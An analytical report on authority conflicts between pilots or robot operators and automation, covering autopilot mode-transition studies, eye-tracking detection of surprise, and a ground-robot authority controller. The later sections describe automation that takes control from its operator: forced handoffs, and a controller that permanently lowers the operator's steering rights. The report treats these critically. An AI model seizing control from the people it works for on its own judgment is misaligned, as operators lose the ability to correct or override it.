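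### The rules of the test autopilot

Pizziol and colleagues put their autopilot together from features of several airliner and light aircraft autopilots. The pilot sets a heading, a target altitude and a vertical speed with knobs on a panel, and a separate system controls the thrust. Three rules cause the trouble:

- If the speed comes within 5 knots of the maximum while the aircraft is level or descending, the autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, which slows the aircraft down.
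- If the aircraft goes above its maximum speed or gets too slow to fly safely, the autopilot disconnects.
- If the vertical speed would take the aircraft away from the target altitude, for example a climb when the target is below, the autopilot levels off.

None of these rules is absurd on its own, but the analysis found three transitions that always leave the net with a dead transition. The paper labels them T1, T2 and T3. This report uses descriptive names instead, because T1 and T2 are also the names of different transitions in the four-place net.

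The overspeed climb (T1) starts with the aircraft levelling off. When its speed nears the maximum, the autopilot begins to climb. The autopilot's token is now in "climb" while the pilot's is still in "level off".

The disconnection (T2) occurs when, for instance, an aircraft is already flying fast and a strong tailwind pushes it past its maximum speed. The autopilot is then off, but the pilot's token is still in "on".

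The blocked descent (T3) combines two rules. As the descending aircraft nears its maximum speed, the first rule calls for a climb. But a climb contradicts the target altitude, which is below the aircraft, so under the second rule the autopilot levels off, even though the pilot asked for a descent.

The cockpit signals all three changes. During the overspeed climb, the display shows the actual vertical speed in red, which no longer matches the number on the panel. When the autopilot disconnects, its indicator disappears from the display and an overspeed alarm sounds. However, the cockpit can't sound two alarms at once, so the overspeed alarm suppresses the one that normally signals a disconnection. The display also shows that the speed protection has blocked the descent.

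These transitions are therefore hidden only if the pilot misses the signal, and the Petri net cannot predict whether the pilot will. For the overspeed climb, Pizziol and colleagues assumed that the pilot would not perceive the change because the feedback was poor. The search for dead transitions shows what follows from such an assumption. A modeler more confident that the pilot would notice the red number could have drawn the same event as a shared transition, and the search would not have flagged it.

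All three transitions matched the automated behaviour pattern, though the match depends partly on where the modeller starts the net. In the simulator, the pilots were climbing when they selected a level-off, and the overspeed climb then cancelled it. A net that included the pilots' command would match the authority limits pattern, in which the automation undoes what the pilot has just done. Under either interpretation, the experiment did not test a side effect.

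### Ten pilots in the simulator

The ten volunteers were general aviation (light aircraft) pilots who worked at a French aerospace engineering school. Their flight experience ranged from 55 to 12,000 hours, with a mean of about 3,000. They averaged only about 314 hours in automated cockpits.

The experimenters told the pilots the real purpose of the study. A 20-minute tutorial explained the autopilot's rules and illustrated each abnormal event with a real flight in which the event had confused the crew. The pilots had to recall the rules correctly at least twice before entering the simulator. Then, during an hour of training, the experimenters provoked all three critical situations, and the pilots had to explain what the autopilot was doing and recover. The 15-minute test flight followed this training.

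The overspeed climb came first. Shortly after takeoff, the air traffic controller asked for a speed of 176 knots, 4 knots below the maximum for that phase. At 1,200 feet, the controller told the pilot to level off immediately because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The autopilot started to level off and then climbed towards the other aircraft.

In the disconnection scenario, the aircraft was climbing to 11,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. At 10,700 feet, a jet stream briefly pushed it over its maximum speed. The autopilot disconnected, so it could no longer stop the climb at 11,000 feet.

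About five minutes later, the controller cleared the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet. At 9,000 feet the controller asked the pilot to accelerate to 325 knots, 5 knots below the maximum, and the aircraft stopped descending.

The experimenters counted a conflict as noticed if the pilot said something like "What is going on here?" or took a relevant action. They counted it as solved if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of where it should have been.

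| Transition | Pilots who met it | Noticed it | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspeed climb (T1) | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection (T2) | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Blocked descent (T3) | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Two pilots each avoided one conflict. One anticipated the overspeed climb and slowed the aircraft in time. The other did not follow the controller's speed instruction during the descent, so the aircraft never approached its maximum speed.

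According to the paper's abstract, eight pilots failed to notice the overspeed climb, but its results table lists seven. The difference may come from how the authors counted. The table is based on reactions during the flight and lists one pilot who noticed the conflict without solving it. In the debriefing, all eight pilots who climbed too high said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the extra altitude. The abstract and table also differ on the blocked descent, which every participant detected according to the abstract, but only eight of nine according to the table.

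The pilots attributed the missed climb to workload. They had just taken off and were concentrating on entering the controller's instructions on the panel. Errors in managing concurrent tasks are common in the cockpit. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems (2023)* cites research that found them in nearly 23% of the aviation incidents reviewed.

The disconnection happened at a quieter time. The pilots were watching the altimeter because they were close to their target altitude, and they noticed that it kept rising. They only had to press the autopilot button, but five of the ten took 18 seconds or longer to make their first relevant move.

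The blocked descent was the most confusing. Only one pilot reported understanding it, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. All of them had explained this behaviour to the experimenters about an hour earlier.

### How far the results support the predictions

The experiment is good evidence that knowing an autopilot's rules is not enough. These pilots had fresh training, knew something odd would happen, and had already recovered from each situation once. An airline pilot who last read about a rare protection mode years ago has none of these advantages, although airline pilots have far more practice with automation in general.

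The experiment gives weaker evidence that the Petri net analysis can predict conflicts. Pizziol and colleagues recorded a conflict whenever one of the three transitions fired, so the 28 conflicts in the table show only that the scenario triggered the autopilot's rules as planned. The pilots' responses are the important evidence, but the hypothesis was easy to confirm. The researchers would consider it validated if some participants failed to solve a conflict, so one failure would have been enough.

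The experimenters also tested only transitions that the analysis had flagged. They could have measured how often pilots lose track of an unflagged change, such as the autopilot leveling off by itself at the target altitude. If pilots missed unflagged changes just as often as flagged ones, the analysis would not help in deciding where to look for conflicts.

The authors claim that their method produces no false positives, because it flags only situations that may remain unsolved. The word "may" makes this claim nearly impossible to refute, because a flagged transition would count as a correct prediction even if 99 out of 100 pilots handled it without difficulty. They do not claim that the method finds every conflict, and the experiment could not have shown that it does.

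The researchers had good reason to expect trouble from these rules before they analysed the net. According to Peysakhovich, the autopilot replicated poor designs from several civil aircraft, and the tutorial had a real incident to illustrate each abnormal event. As with the MD-88, the method found faults that people already knew about. A more demanding test would be to apply the method to an autopilot that someone else had designed and record the predictions before anyone looked at the incident reports.

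The paper reports that pilots solved the three transitions at significantly different rates (Cochran's Q = 6.4, p < 0.05). Cochran's Q compares success rates when the same people face several conditions. Counting only the eight pilots who met all three conflicts reproduces the reported value. The test doesn't measure the method's accuracy, because the analysis treated the three transitions alike.

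The cause of the difference is unclear too. Every pilot faced the conflicts in the same order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results. Workload also differed between the phases of flight. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The conflicts also differed in how much time the pilots had. To solve the overspeed climb, they had to stay within 100 feet of the altitude where they had levelled off. An aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute covers that distance in 6 seconds. After the disconnection, the limit was 500 feet above the target, which an aircraft climbing steadily from 10,700 feet would pass after about 32 seconds. In the blocked descent, level flight would put the aircraft 500 feet off its intended path after 30 seconds. These figures are rough because an aircraft doesn't change its vertical speed instantly. The pilot who solved the overspeed climb made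 his first relevant move after 9 seconds. But the figures fit the longer reaction times well. In the blocked descent, a pilot who reacted after 25 seconds succeeded, while one who reacted after 27 did not.

The strict limit may therefore partly explain the low success rate in the overspeed climb, but not why seven of the nine pilots showed no sign of noticing it.

### Redesign, explain or train

A designer who finds a critical transition can change the mode logic, improve the feedback or train the pilots. Pizziol and colleagues think changing the logic is the most effective option but isn't always available. Their example is the autopilot's disconnection, which can't be removed because no autopilot can fly an aircraft outside the speed range for which its control laws work.

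Others question whether the disconnection has to be abrupt. *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts (2013)* reports on work by Eric Geiselman and colleagues, who consider sudden disconnection a design flaw that creates unnecessary emergencies. Geiselman compares it to a pilot who throws up his hands and blurts out "Your plane!" to the copilot. The two positions are compatible, because an autopilot may have to give up control at some point but could warn the pilot first, while the speed is still rising.

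The experiment suggests that training alone is a poor remedy, since most of the pilots could not handle the overspeed climb or the blocked descent straight after practising them. *Reexamining automation surprise*, a summary of Romane Dubus's doctoral thesis by the French computer science laboratory LISN, traces many surprises to the design of the display of active modes and the panel on which pilots select them. The display is hard to interpret and has not changed since the 1970s, and a single control on the panel often does several things. Dubus argues that manufacturers have used training and procedures to work around these flaws instead of correcting them.

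### Inferring what the pilot has missed

Even a well-designed autopilot will make some changes that a pilot misses, so researchers have also tried to detect conflicts during flight. Pizziol and colleagues presented their 2012 models as a step towards such detection.

Cockpit software can detect the autopilot's mode but not the pilot's belief. A designer analysing the system in advance can consider both the case where the pilot perceives the signal and the case where the pilot misses it, but during a flight the software has to work out which has happened.

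A pseudo-firing leaves the pilot's marking uncertain for the time being. After the autopilot signals a change from S1 to S2, the marking can stand for S2 if the pilot understood the signal, S1 if the pilot missed it, or some other state S3 if the pilot misread it. A Petri net with such markings is called possibilistic because it uses possibility theory to represent how plausible each alternative is.

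Possibility theory gives every alternative a degree between 0 and 1, where 0 means impossible and 1 means entirely plausible. Unlike probabilities, the degrees do not have to add up to 1, but at least one alternative must have degree 1. The certainty of a statement is 1 minus the degree of the most plausible alternative that contradicts it. The theory suits a cockpit because an expert can judge which errors are more plausible than others, even though nobody has reliable statistics on how often pilots miss a particular message.

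Pizziol and colleagues planned a model with three assumptions: the pilot's mental model matches the operating manual, the pilot can miss signals, and missing a signal is more likely than a slip or some other error. When the pilot does something wrong, the software looks for an earlier signal that would make the action reasonable if the pilot had missed it.

The MD-88 captain's turn of the vertical speed wheel can illustrate this, with made-up degrees. The autopilot has just signalled that it is levelling off. The software gives degree 1 to the captain having noticed the signal and 0.7 to his having missed it, so the certainty that he knows is only 0.3. Then he turns the wheel and cancels the level-off. This would be normal if he had missed the signal, so that explanation keeps its 0.7. If he knew, he must have made a slip, to which the software gives a degree of only 0.2. The usual next step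 is to raise the best remaining explanation to 1. The certainty that he missed the signal is now 0.8, and the software could warn him while the aircraft is still below 5,000 feet.

Pizziol (2013) developed the possibilistic model further in his doctoral thesis, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems*. He also defined a scale for how far an operator's action can be reversed, since a system should let operators undo errors it cannot prevent.

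Software can infer from a pilot's actions that the pilot doesn't know the mode only when those actions would make no sense to someone who did. In the overspeed climb, most pilots kept entering headings and altitudes, which a well-informed pilot might also have done for a few seconds. Pilots' actions provide the least evidence of a conflict when the pilots haven't noticed it.

### Eye movements during a surprise

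Where a pilot looks may provide the missing information. For *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015) recorded pilots' eye movements during the blocked descent, with the same autopilot rules. Peysakhovich analysed the recordings and describes the experiment in detail.

Sixteen pilots from the same engineering school took part, averaging about 1,400 flight hours. They had a tutorial and an hour of training much like those in the earlier study, but the ten-minute test flight contained only one conflict. When they were at 9,000 feet, the controller told them to accelerate to 325 knots and descend because another aircraft was approaching at their altitude, but the autopilot levelled off instead of descending.

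Fourteen of the sixteen pilots noticed that something was wrong. Seven understood the situation and began the right recovery within the 30 seconds available, after 18 seconds on average. They only had to turn down the selected speed. In the 2014 experiment, one pilot in nine had solved the same conflict. The 2015 pilots may have done better because they had not faced two other conflicts first, but with groups this small the difference could also be due to chance.

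The eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Peysakhovich compared the 15 seconds after the autopilot's mode change with 15 seconds of routine flying two minutes earlier. He combined the counts into a ratio:

R = (saccades + short fixations) / long fixations.

The ratio is high when a pilot is searching the cockpit and low when the pilot is taking in information. It was about five times as high during the conflict as before it (p < 0.001), so the pilots were searching the cockpit for an explanation but taking in little information.

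*Eye-tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit scan* (Dolan, 2020) describes similar findings from a study of 22 general aviation pilots. The study compared flights with unexpected events to flights on which the pilots had a warning.

This result is still far from a detector. Peysakhovich chose which fixations counted as short or long by testing many durations, in steps of 20 milliseconds, and keeping those that differed between the two periods. He then tested the ratio on the same recordings. A ratio chosen this way is bound to perform well on the data it came from, so a fair test would need new pilots.

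His next experiment suggests that the settings do not carry over easily. Twelve airline crews had to break off a landing in a simulator, and the analysis again selected the fixation durations that best separated the two phases of flight. Short fixations had lasted 80 to 120 milliseconds and long ones 240 to 260 in the first experiment, but the ranges were now 40 to 80 and 340 to 500, with a medium group in between. The ratio also depended on the pilot's job. It fell for the pilot who was flying and was higher throughout for the pilot monitoring the instruments, whose job requires looking around. A high ratio can therefore mean either that a pilot is confused or that the pilot is doing the job well.

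In *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) found that operators' attention narrowed when they came into conflict with a ground robot, so a detector based on wider searching would miss this kind of conflict.

False alarms would also be a problem because surprises are rare. Peysakhovich cites a survey of 186 airline pilots, who experienced an automation surprise about once a month on average. If a pilot flies 60 hours a month and software assesses every 15-second period separately, it makes 14,400 assessments a month. If it wrongly reported a surprise in 1% of them, the pilot would get about 144 false alarms for each real surprise.

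### Explaining the change without reading the pilot

A simpler approach is to monitor the autopilot instead of the pilot. Dehais and colleagues also tried a demonstrator that explains silent mode changes to the pilot. Software can detect these changes exactly, so it doesn't have to infer what the pilot believes.

In their 2014 paper, Pizziol and colleagues had already proposed generating such explanations from the events that trigger a transition. For the blocked descent, they suggested the message "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". Most pilots in that situation saw that the aircraft was not descending but did not know why. The message would give the reason and imply the remedy, which is to slow down.

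A message like this might help less in the overspeed climb. The cockpit already displayed the wrong vertical speed in red, and most of the pilots didn't see it because they were busy with the panel. A text message would compete for the same attention within a few seconds. Since the software would not detect which changes the pilot had already noticed, it would either explain many unnecessarily or need the designer to choose the important ones in advance.

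### Assistants that respond to the pilot's gaze

Eye tracking could help with that choice even if it cannot recognise confusion. Peysakhovich and colleagues propose basic limits, for each instrument and phase of flight, on how long a pilot may look at the instrument and how long both pilots may leave it unchecked. If the crew exceeded a limit, the cockpit would alert them or briefly hide an instrument that was holding too much of their attention.

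One of their examples includes an authority conflict on an Air France Boeing 777 in November 2011. The aircraft was about to land in Paris when an alarm indicated that the automatic landing mode had changed, and the crew decided to go around. The pilot flying pressed the switch that disconnects the automatic thrust control instead of the one that starts a go-around. He pulled the nose up while the autopilot was still commanding a descent. His colleague was watching the flaps retract, which takes about ten seconds, and did not notice. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, called out "pitch attitude" twice, and the crew recovered.

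An eye tracker could have detected that nobody was looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the nose is up or down. That would have been enough here, and it is simpler than diagnosing surprise. However, it is easier to identify the right instrument to monitor after the event. Peysakhovich and colleagues also point out that people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows, so the rules can detect only that a pilot has not looked.

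Reliability was the main obstacle in 2018. Certification rules allow a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 for a system whose failure would have minor effects, and the eye trackers then available tracked the eyes less than 99.9% of the time. If the aircraft changed its configuration or took control based on the crew's gaze, a failure could be catastrophic, and the limit would be between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, depending on the class of aircraft. The authors expected gaze-based alerts within a decade, but did not expect gaze-based transfers of control for at least 20 years.

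*FOCUS*, by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, describes a 2024 prototype that ran into this problem. The prototype assists a pilot who is flying alone and has just been startled. It puts a coloured box around any important reading the pilot has neglected and removes the box when the pilot looks at it. It also brightens and dims the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing, and a wristband simulates a calm heartbeat of 60 beats per minute.

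Five pilots tried the assistant in an Airbus A320 simulator. In one scenario, lightning struck during the approach and disconnected the automation. Three of the pilots also flew a second, in which the cargo shifted just after takeoff. The red boxes around readings were the most useful part. One pilot had missed a change in speed and was glad that the assistant pointed it out. But the eye tracker several times failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading or runway alignment, so boxes stayed around readings they had already checked. Some pilots found the number of boxes overwhelming and did not know where to look first.

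The calming features helped less. Pilots struggled to follow the breathing lights while dealing with the emergency, and none noticed the heartbeat on their wrist. The pilots were unsure whether the assistant reduced the effects of startle.

The researchers had not built the part of FOCUS that would detect startle, so one of them performed that role during the tests. The trial therefore shows how pilots react to well-timed help, but not that software could identify the right moment. It also included no comparison with flights without the assistant. Small trials are typical of this work. One study, which Li of Cranfield University took part in, had four professional pilots and examined an assistant that shares tasks with the pilot after an engine failure or when a pilot is incapacitated.

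In a larger experiment in 2026, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) examined what should happen once software has estimated the pilot's state. Twenty-four Army aviators worked on simultaneous computer tasks resembling those in a cockpit, while a model of their workload controlled when automation became available. In some sessions, the display also showed what the automation was doing and why. The handoff was either voluntary, with the aviators deciding whether to activate the automation, or forced, with the automation taking over whether they wanted it or not. The experimenters measured the effects on workload, situational awareness and trust. Forced handoffs go beyond the assistants described so far, because an estimate of the pilot's state then determines who is in control.

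## A ground robot turns back while its operator is still driving it

A machine can also take control without estimating the operator's state. In an experiment at ISAE, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, a ground robot headed back to base because its battery was low while its operator was still driving it by hand. Most of the operators kept driving and never found out why the robot kept leaving. The researchers designed a controller to resolve such conflicts and tested one of its actions, which briefly replaces the operator's video with the missing information.

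### Three alerts that most operators missed

The operators sat in a closed room and could not see the robot, which was outdoors. Their screen showed panoramic video from the robot's camera, a map, and small panels for the battery, the piloting mode and the current stage of the mission. In supervised mode, the robot drove itself between waypoints. The operators could take over by moving a joystick and kept control until they let go.

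During the four-minute mission, the robot drove to a search area and found a black metal target with red stripes. The operator then received a message to take over and compare the texts on the front and back of the target, "OK" and "KO". Reading them took careful driving because the camera had to be within 1.5 metres of the target.

In the middle of this task, an experimenter triggered a simulated low-battery event. The robot switched to supervised mode and started back to base by the shortest route. Three alerts appeared on the screen. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode display flashed twice and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the mission stage changed to "back to base".

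The joystick still worked. The robot rolled away whenever the operator released the joystick and returned to manual control whenever the operator moved it. Tessier and Dehais classify this as mutual preemption over the robot's navigation.

*Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) reports that the operators had 20 minutes of driving practice and a briefing on four possible hazards: a low battery, a communication breakdown, loss of the GPS signal and a failure of the ultrasound sensors. If the battery ran low, they were told to let the robot return immediately. The operators practised each hazard once, and the experimenters then checked that they had understood the procedures.

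Mercier and colleagues report that 10 of 14 operators still persisted with the target. The other four took 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds to understand the conflict. An eye tracker recorded which alerts each operator looked at.

| Alerts the operator looked at | Understood | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Battery and at least one other | 4 | 0 |
| Battery only | 0 | 1 |
| Mode and mission stage | 0 | 2 |
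| Mode only | 0 | 3 |
| Mission stage only | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

All four operators who understood had looked at the battery icon and at least one other alert. Two operators looked at both the mode and mission stage panels and still did not understand. Those panels show that the robot is going home but not why.

Looking at the battery might not have been enough, though. One operator looked at it without understanding, and operators who already suspected a failure would have had a reason to check it. Seven of the ten who persisted had looked at an alert.

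### Stress, narrowed attention and perseveration

In their 2012 paper on the same scenario, Dehais and colleagues analysed the heart rate and gaze of 13 operators, nine of whom persisted. None of the nine looked at the battery icon during the conflict, but the other four all did.

| During the conflict | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 16.8 | 3.2 |
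| Share of looking time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Number of screen areas looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |

These differences fit the idea that conflict causes stress and narrows attention, but they may partly reflect what people were doing, because those still trying to read a target had to watch the video, while those who had given up the task could relax. The four who let the robot turn back had also looked around more from the start of the mission and had lower heart rates before the failure. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such differences might predict who is prone to tunnelling, but four people are too few to establish this, and the paper reports no significance tests for them.

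"Perseveration" may be the right word for what the nine did. Psychologists distinguish several kinds, including the relevant one here, staying in a way of thinking that no longer fits. All nine said afterwards that they had noticed none of the alerts, so as far as they knew, reading the target was still the right thing to do. But they were surprised to see the robot keep driving off, and they spent the 50 seconds they had pulling it back instead of looking for a cause.

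Dehais and colleagues offer two explanations. First, people find it harder to drop a goal the longer and more strongly they have committed to it, and reading the target was the purpose of the mission. Second, people with competing goals often miss the first failure of an automated system. The robot's automation was working correctly, but it may have looked broken to someone who had missed the alerts.

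### The plan as a graph of resources

In this first experiment, the robot's software kept to the return plan whatever the operator did. Mercier and colleagues designed an authority controller so that the robot would detect the conflict and respond to it. *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, gives the fullest description of the controller.

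The controller works from the robot's plan. A planning program produces a list of tasks, each with preconditions and effects. A task depends on an earlier one if it needs something the earlier one produces. Drawing these dependencies as arrows gives a graph of resources. Tasks, constraints and goals also count as resources here.

In the graph for driving to a destination, reaching the destination requires navigation, which requires energy, information about the robot's position, control of the steering wheel, and a safe distance from obstacles. If any of these four is lost, the robot cannot navigate, so it cannot reach the destination.

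Each resource has its own Petri net, and all the nets share the same structure. Some places record fixed properties, such as whether several tasks can use the resource at once. Others record whether the resource is currently present, whether a task is using it, and how many users it has. The steering wheel can have only one user at a time, but one agent can take it from another. Each arrow in the graph also has its own small net. The colour of that net's token identifies the agent who made the connection, so the software can distinguish the robot's claims on a resource from the operator's.

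Mercier and colleagues then define a conflict as an unwanted marking of a resource's net, and there are only two kinds:

- In a preemption conflict, a resource that allows one user has two.
- In a destruction conflict, a resource is absent while a task is still using it. The cause may be a breakdown, a failed task or a violated constraint.

A battery can run down without anyone competing for it, so a destruction conflict is not always an authority conflict. But it can lead to one if the robot responds by taking the steering from the operator.

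Every resource has the same net, so the controller only has to look for two unwanted markings and does not need Pizziol and colleagues' search for dead transitions. However, it can detect only conflicts that affect a resource in the plan. If an operator has the wrong mode in mind but has not yet acted on it, every resource looks normal.

### From a new plan to new rights

Another kind of Petri net represents the rights of the robot and the operator over a resource. It has a single token and six places, one for each combination of rights the two can hold. Each transition raises or lowers one agent's rights by one step, for example from access to preemption.

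When a conflict appears, the controller finds everything in the graph that depends on the affected resource and looks up both agents' rights. It then has the planner search for a new plan that keeps every goal and leaves the rights unchanged. This plan can include giving the operator information. If the planner finds no such plan, it may change some of the rights, which makes more plans possible. If it still finds no plan, it drops one or more goals.

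With this order, the software reduces the operator's authority before it gives up even a minor goal, which a designer might not want.

Mercier and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an operator who takes the "steering wheel" during automatic navigation. This is their name for control of the robot's heading, which the operator sets with the joystick.

| Event | Conflict | Robot's right to steer | Operator's right to steer | Solution |
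|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives to its destination | None | Access | Preemption | None needed |
| Operator moves the joystick | Preemption, over the steering wheel | Access | Preemption | Operator drives, and the robot resumes when the operator lets go |
| Operator drives too close to an obstacle | Destruction, of the safe distance | Preemption | Access | Robot takes the steering wheel and restores the distance |
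| Distance is safe again | None | Preemption | Access | Operator drives again |

When the operator moves the joystick, the operator and the robot's software are both using the steering wheel. The operator has the stronger right to it and therefore prevails. The software has no information about where the operator is going, so it adds the operator's goal to the graph as an unknown destination. The robot can satisfy both goals without any change in rights by letting the operator finish and then continuing toward its own goal.

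With the obstacle, however, no plan can restore the safe distance while the operator controls the steering. The software therefore raises the robot's right from access to preemption, then lowers the operator's from preemption to access. The robot can now take the steering wheel for an emergency manoeuvre. Unlike normal navigation, this manoeuvre doesn't require a safe distance before it starts, because its purpose is to create one.

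Once the distance is safe, the robot releases the steering wheel and the operator can drive again. Mercier and colleagues describe the robot's gain in authority as temporary in the English report, but in the French article the changed rights stay in force after the manoeuvre. After one close approach to an obstacle, the operator would then have no right to take the steering wheel back for the rest of the mission, unless a later conflict changed the rights again. Mercier and colleagues leave open which criteria should justify gaining or losing authority, a question they call meta-authority.

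The result also depends on the robot's sensors. If a faulty sensor reported an obstacle that was not there, the same steps would take the steering from an operator who could see on the video that the way was clear.

### Where the countermeasure came from

In the battery scenario, energy is the destroyed resource. The controller's solution is meant to get the robot back to base and to make the operator understand why it is going. Returning the robot would not end the conflict by itself, because an operator who does not understand will keep trying to take over. But the explanation was already on the screen in the first experiment, and most operators missed it.

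The planned remedy, called a cognitive countermeasure, briefly removes the display the operator is fixed on and shows the missing information in its place. It is based on a theory by the psychologists Posner and Dehaene that a person shifting attention must disengage from one thing, move to another and engage with it. An alarm gives the operator something new to look at but doesn't help them disengage, which removing the display is meant to do.

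The idea came from cockpit experiments. *GHOST*, by Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron, describes a preliminary study in which ten pilots had to manage their fuel while following a flight plan in a simulator. One was convinced that waypoint 5 was the refuelling area, although the cockpit map showed otherwise. When his fuel level did not rise, he assumed that he had missed the waypoint and turned back to it. He kept doing this, growing more and more stressed, until he ran out of fuel.

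GHOST was a simulator in which an experimenter could make the pilot's instruments blink, fade or go blank. In the main scenarios, pilots flew from Toulouse-Blagnac to Francazal airport, where bad weather hid the runway. The safe decision was to return to Blagnac. If a pilot kept trying to land, the experimenter could replace the navigation display with two short warnings for a few seconds. The central display then showed a message that visibility was low and an instruction to fly back.

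Seven pilots flew without the countermeasure, and none turned back. Four of them crashed, and the other three landed only because the runway happened to appear between two fog banks. Of the 12 pilots who received the countermeasure, nine returned to Blagnac. Two of the other three said they had carried on deliberately to test the simulator. The third, who had circled the airport five times before the countermeasure came, more than any other pilot, did not notice it. Dehais and colleagues infer that perseveration becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. This inference is plausible but rests on one pilot.

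Pilots ignored the first version of the message, "Don't land", because they took it for a bug in the simulator. When the experimenters changed it to "Fly back to Blagnac" or "Immediate overshoot" (an instruction to break off the landing), pilots followed it at once. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from telling pilots what to do, whether or not a display disappeared first.

Nothing competed with these pilots for the controls, so GHOST did not test an authority conflict. The robot experiment did.

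### The countermeasure in the robot experiment

The 2011 study by Dehais and colleagues compared 12 operators who had only the three alerts with 11 who also received the countermeasure. For the second group, the video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then appeared in its place for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored video for three more. The robot stood still during this sequence.

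Without the countermeasure, eight of the 12 operators persisted with the target. With it, all 11 noticed the failure and 10 let the robot return. Even with groups this small, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts, p ≈ 0.009).

| During the battery failure | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 11.5 | 1.6 |
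| Share of looking time spent on the video | 91% | 60% |
| Number of screen areas looked at | 4.7 | 7.8 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Operators without the countermeasure switched their gaze between areas about a third less often than before, while those with it did so more than four times as often as before. As in the comparison of the nine and the four, some of this follows from the decision itself, since operators who had given up the target no longer needed the video. The video was also missing for the first few seconds.

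The operators' first eye movement is better evidence that removing the display had an effect. In the one second between the video disappearing and the explanation appearing, nine of the 11 operators looked at another part of the screen. Five looked at the battery icon, three at the mission stage and one at the map.

Published counts for these experiments differ, and adding them together would be a mistake.

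| Report | Persisted without countermeasure | Let the robot return with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12 at once |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2012 | 9 of 13 | Not included |
| Tessier and Dehais, 2012 | 9 of 13 | 9 of 11 at once |

The operators without the countermeasure are almost certainly the same people in every report. Exactly four of them let the robot go each time, and only the number who persisted changes. The share of looking time spent on the video is also nearly the same, at 91.3% for the nine who persisted and the four who let go combined in the 2012 paper, and 91.1% for the 12 operators in the 2011 paper.

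According to a note in the 2011 paper, the countermeasure group originally had 12 members, but the researchers removed one because of an eye-tracking problem. In the 2010 report, 10 of the 12 yielded at once, one yielded after 26 seconds and one drove on for 50 seconds. If the person removed was one of the 10, nine of the remaining 11 yielded at once and 10 yielded in the end, which matches both later counts. The reports would then describe about 26 people in total, so they would not independently confirm one another.

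### How much the result supports

The study compared the countermeasure with the ordinary alerts, but not with the same explanation shown over the video while the video stayed visible. The operators were staring at the video, so a message there might have worked nearly as well. The eye movements suggest that removing the video helps shift attention, but the study cannot show how much this adds to a well-placed message.

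The timing of the countermeasure also limits the result. Mercier and colleagues write that the controller sent it because eye tracking showed that the operator had missed the alerts. According to the 2011 paper, however, it appeared at the same moment as the battery failure, before anyone could have persisted. The experiment therefore tested whether the countermeasure could prevent perseveration. It may be harder to stop an operator who has been fighting the robot for half a minute, as the GHOST pilot who circled five times suggests.

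Software that steps in only when necessary would have to recognise tunnelling. Tessier and Dehais combined heart rate and measures of gaze into an index of tunnelling, and show results for two operators. The index rose to its highest level and stayed there for the operator who never understood the conflict, while for the one who did, it fell to its lowest level within about ten seconds of the end of the conflict. But the index had already become high for both operators during manual driving, when the task required them to concentrate on the video, so it could not distinguish tunnelling from ordinary concentration in time to be useful.

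Mistakes would matter because hiding information can itself cause an accident. Dehais and colleagues would reserve the countermeasure for serious dangers, such as a threatened collision, when ordinary alerts have failed. *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested a milder version that leaves the display visible, tinting air traffic controllers' whole screen orange-red for 0.3 seconds. The controllers were not told about the flash beforehand. The effect was strongest among the half who worked out what it was for, and their detection rate was 91.7%.

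A larger limitation is that the robot's goal was right by design. The instructions required an immediate return, so the researchers could count every operator who yielded as a success. The experiment therefore shows that a countermeasure can get people to accept a machine's decision, but not that they would reject a wrong one. Ten of the 11 operators acted on a simulated battery failure that they had no reason to doubt. A faulty battery sensor would have produced the same screen and probably the same response.

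Dehais and colleagues (2012) acknowledge that their sample was small and that they used only one kind of conflict. The operators without the countermeasure were all defence staff at the same school, and nothing serious was at stake if the robot stopped in a field.

The experiment also tested only one action of the authority controller. In the French article, Mercier and colleagues list what was still untested, including whether the robot can adapt its plan when an operator takes over unexpectedly and whether it can take authority when the operator does nothing or disappears. The case in which the robot takes the steering wheel to keep a safe distance was a worked example that no operator experienced.

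### An operator who understood and kept driving

One operator in the 2011 study understood the message but drove on for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended, believing the battery had enough power left. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) gives the same reason for both operators who did not yield at once, and adds that they wanted to stay near the targets.

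For most operators, the dispute was a knowledge conflict. They had agreed beforehand that a low battery meant going home, so the dispute ended once they knew about the battery. The operator who drove on had the same information but ranked the target above an immediate return. More information about the robot's plan would not have changed that, although a reliable estimate of the remaining driving time might have. This operator and the robot disagreed about goals, and resolving that requires either a compromise, such as 30 more seconds at the target, or a rule about who prevails.

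In the experiment, the joystick always overrode the robot. The controller's model of the same situation gives the robot the right of preemption and the operator only the right of access, so under the model the operator could not have taken back the steering. The researchers did not enforce those rights, so the experiment does not show how operators who disagree with the robot would react if they could not overrule it.

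## Search robots that trade control with their operators

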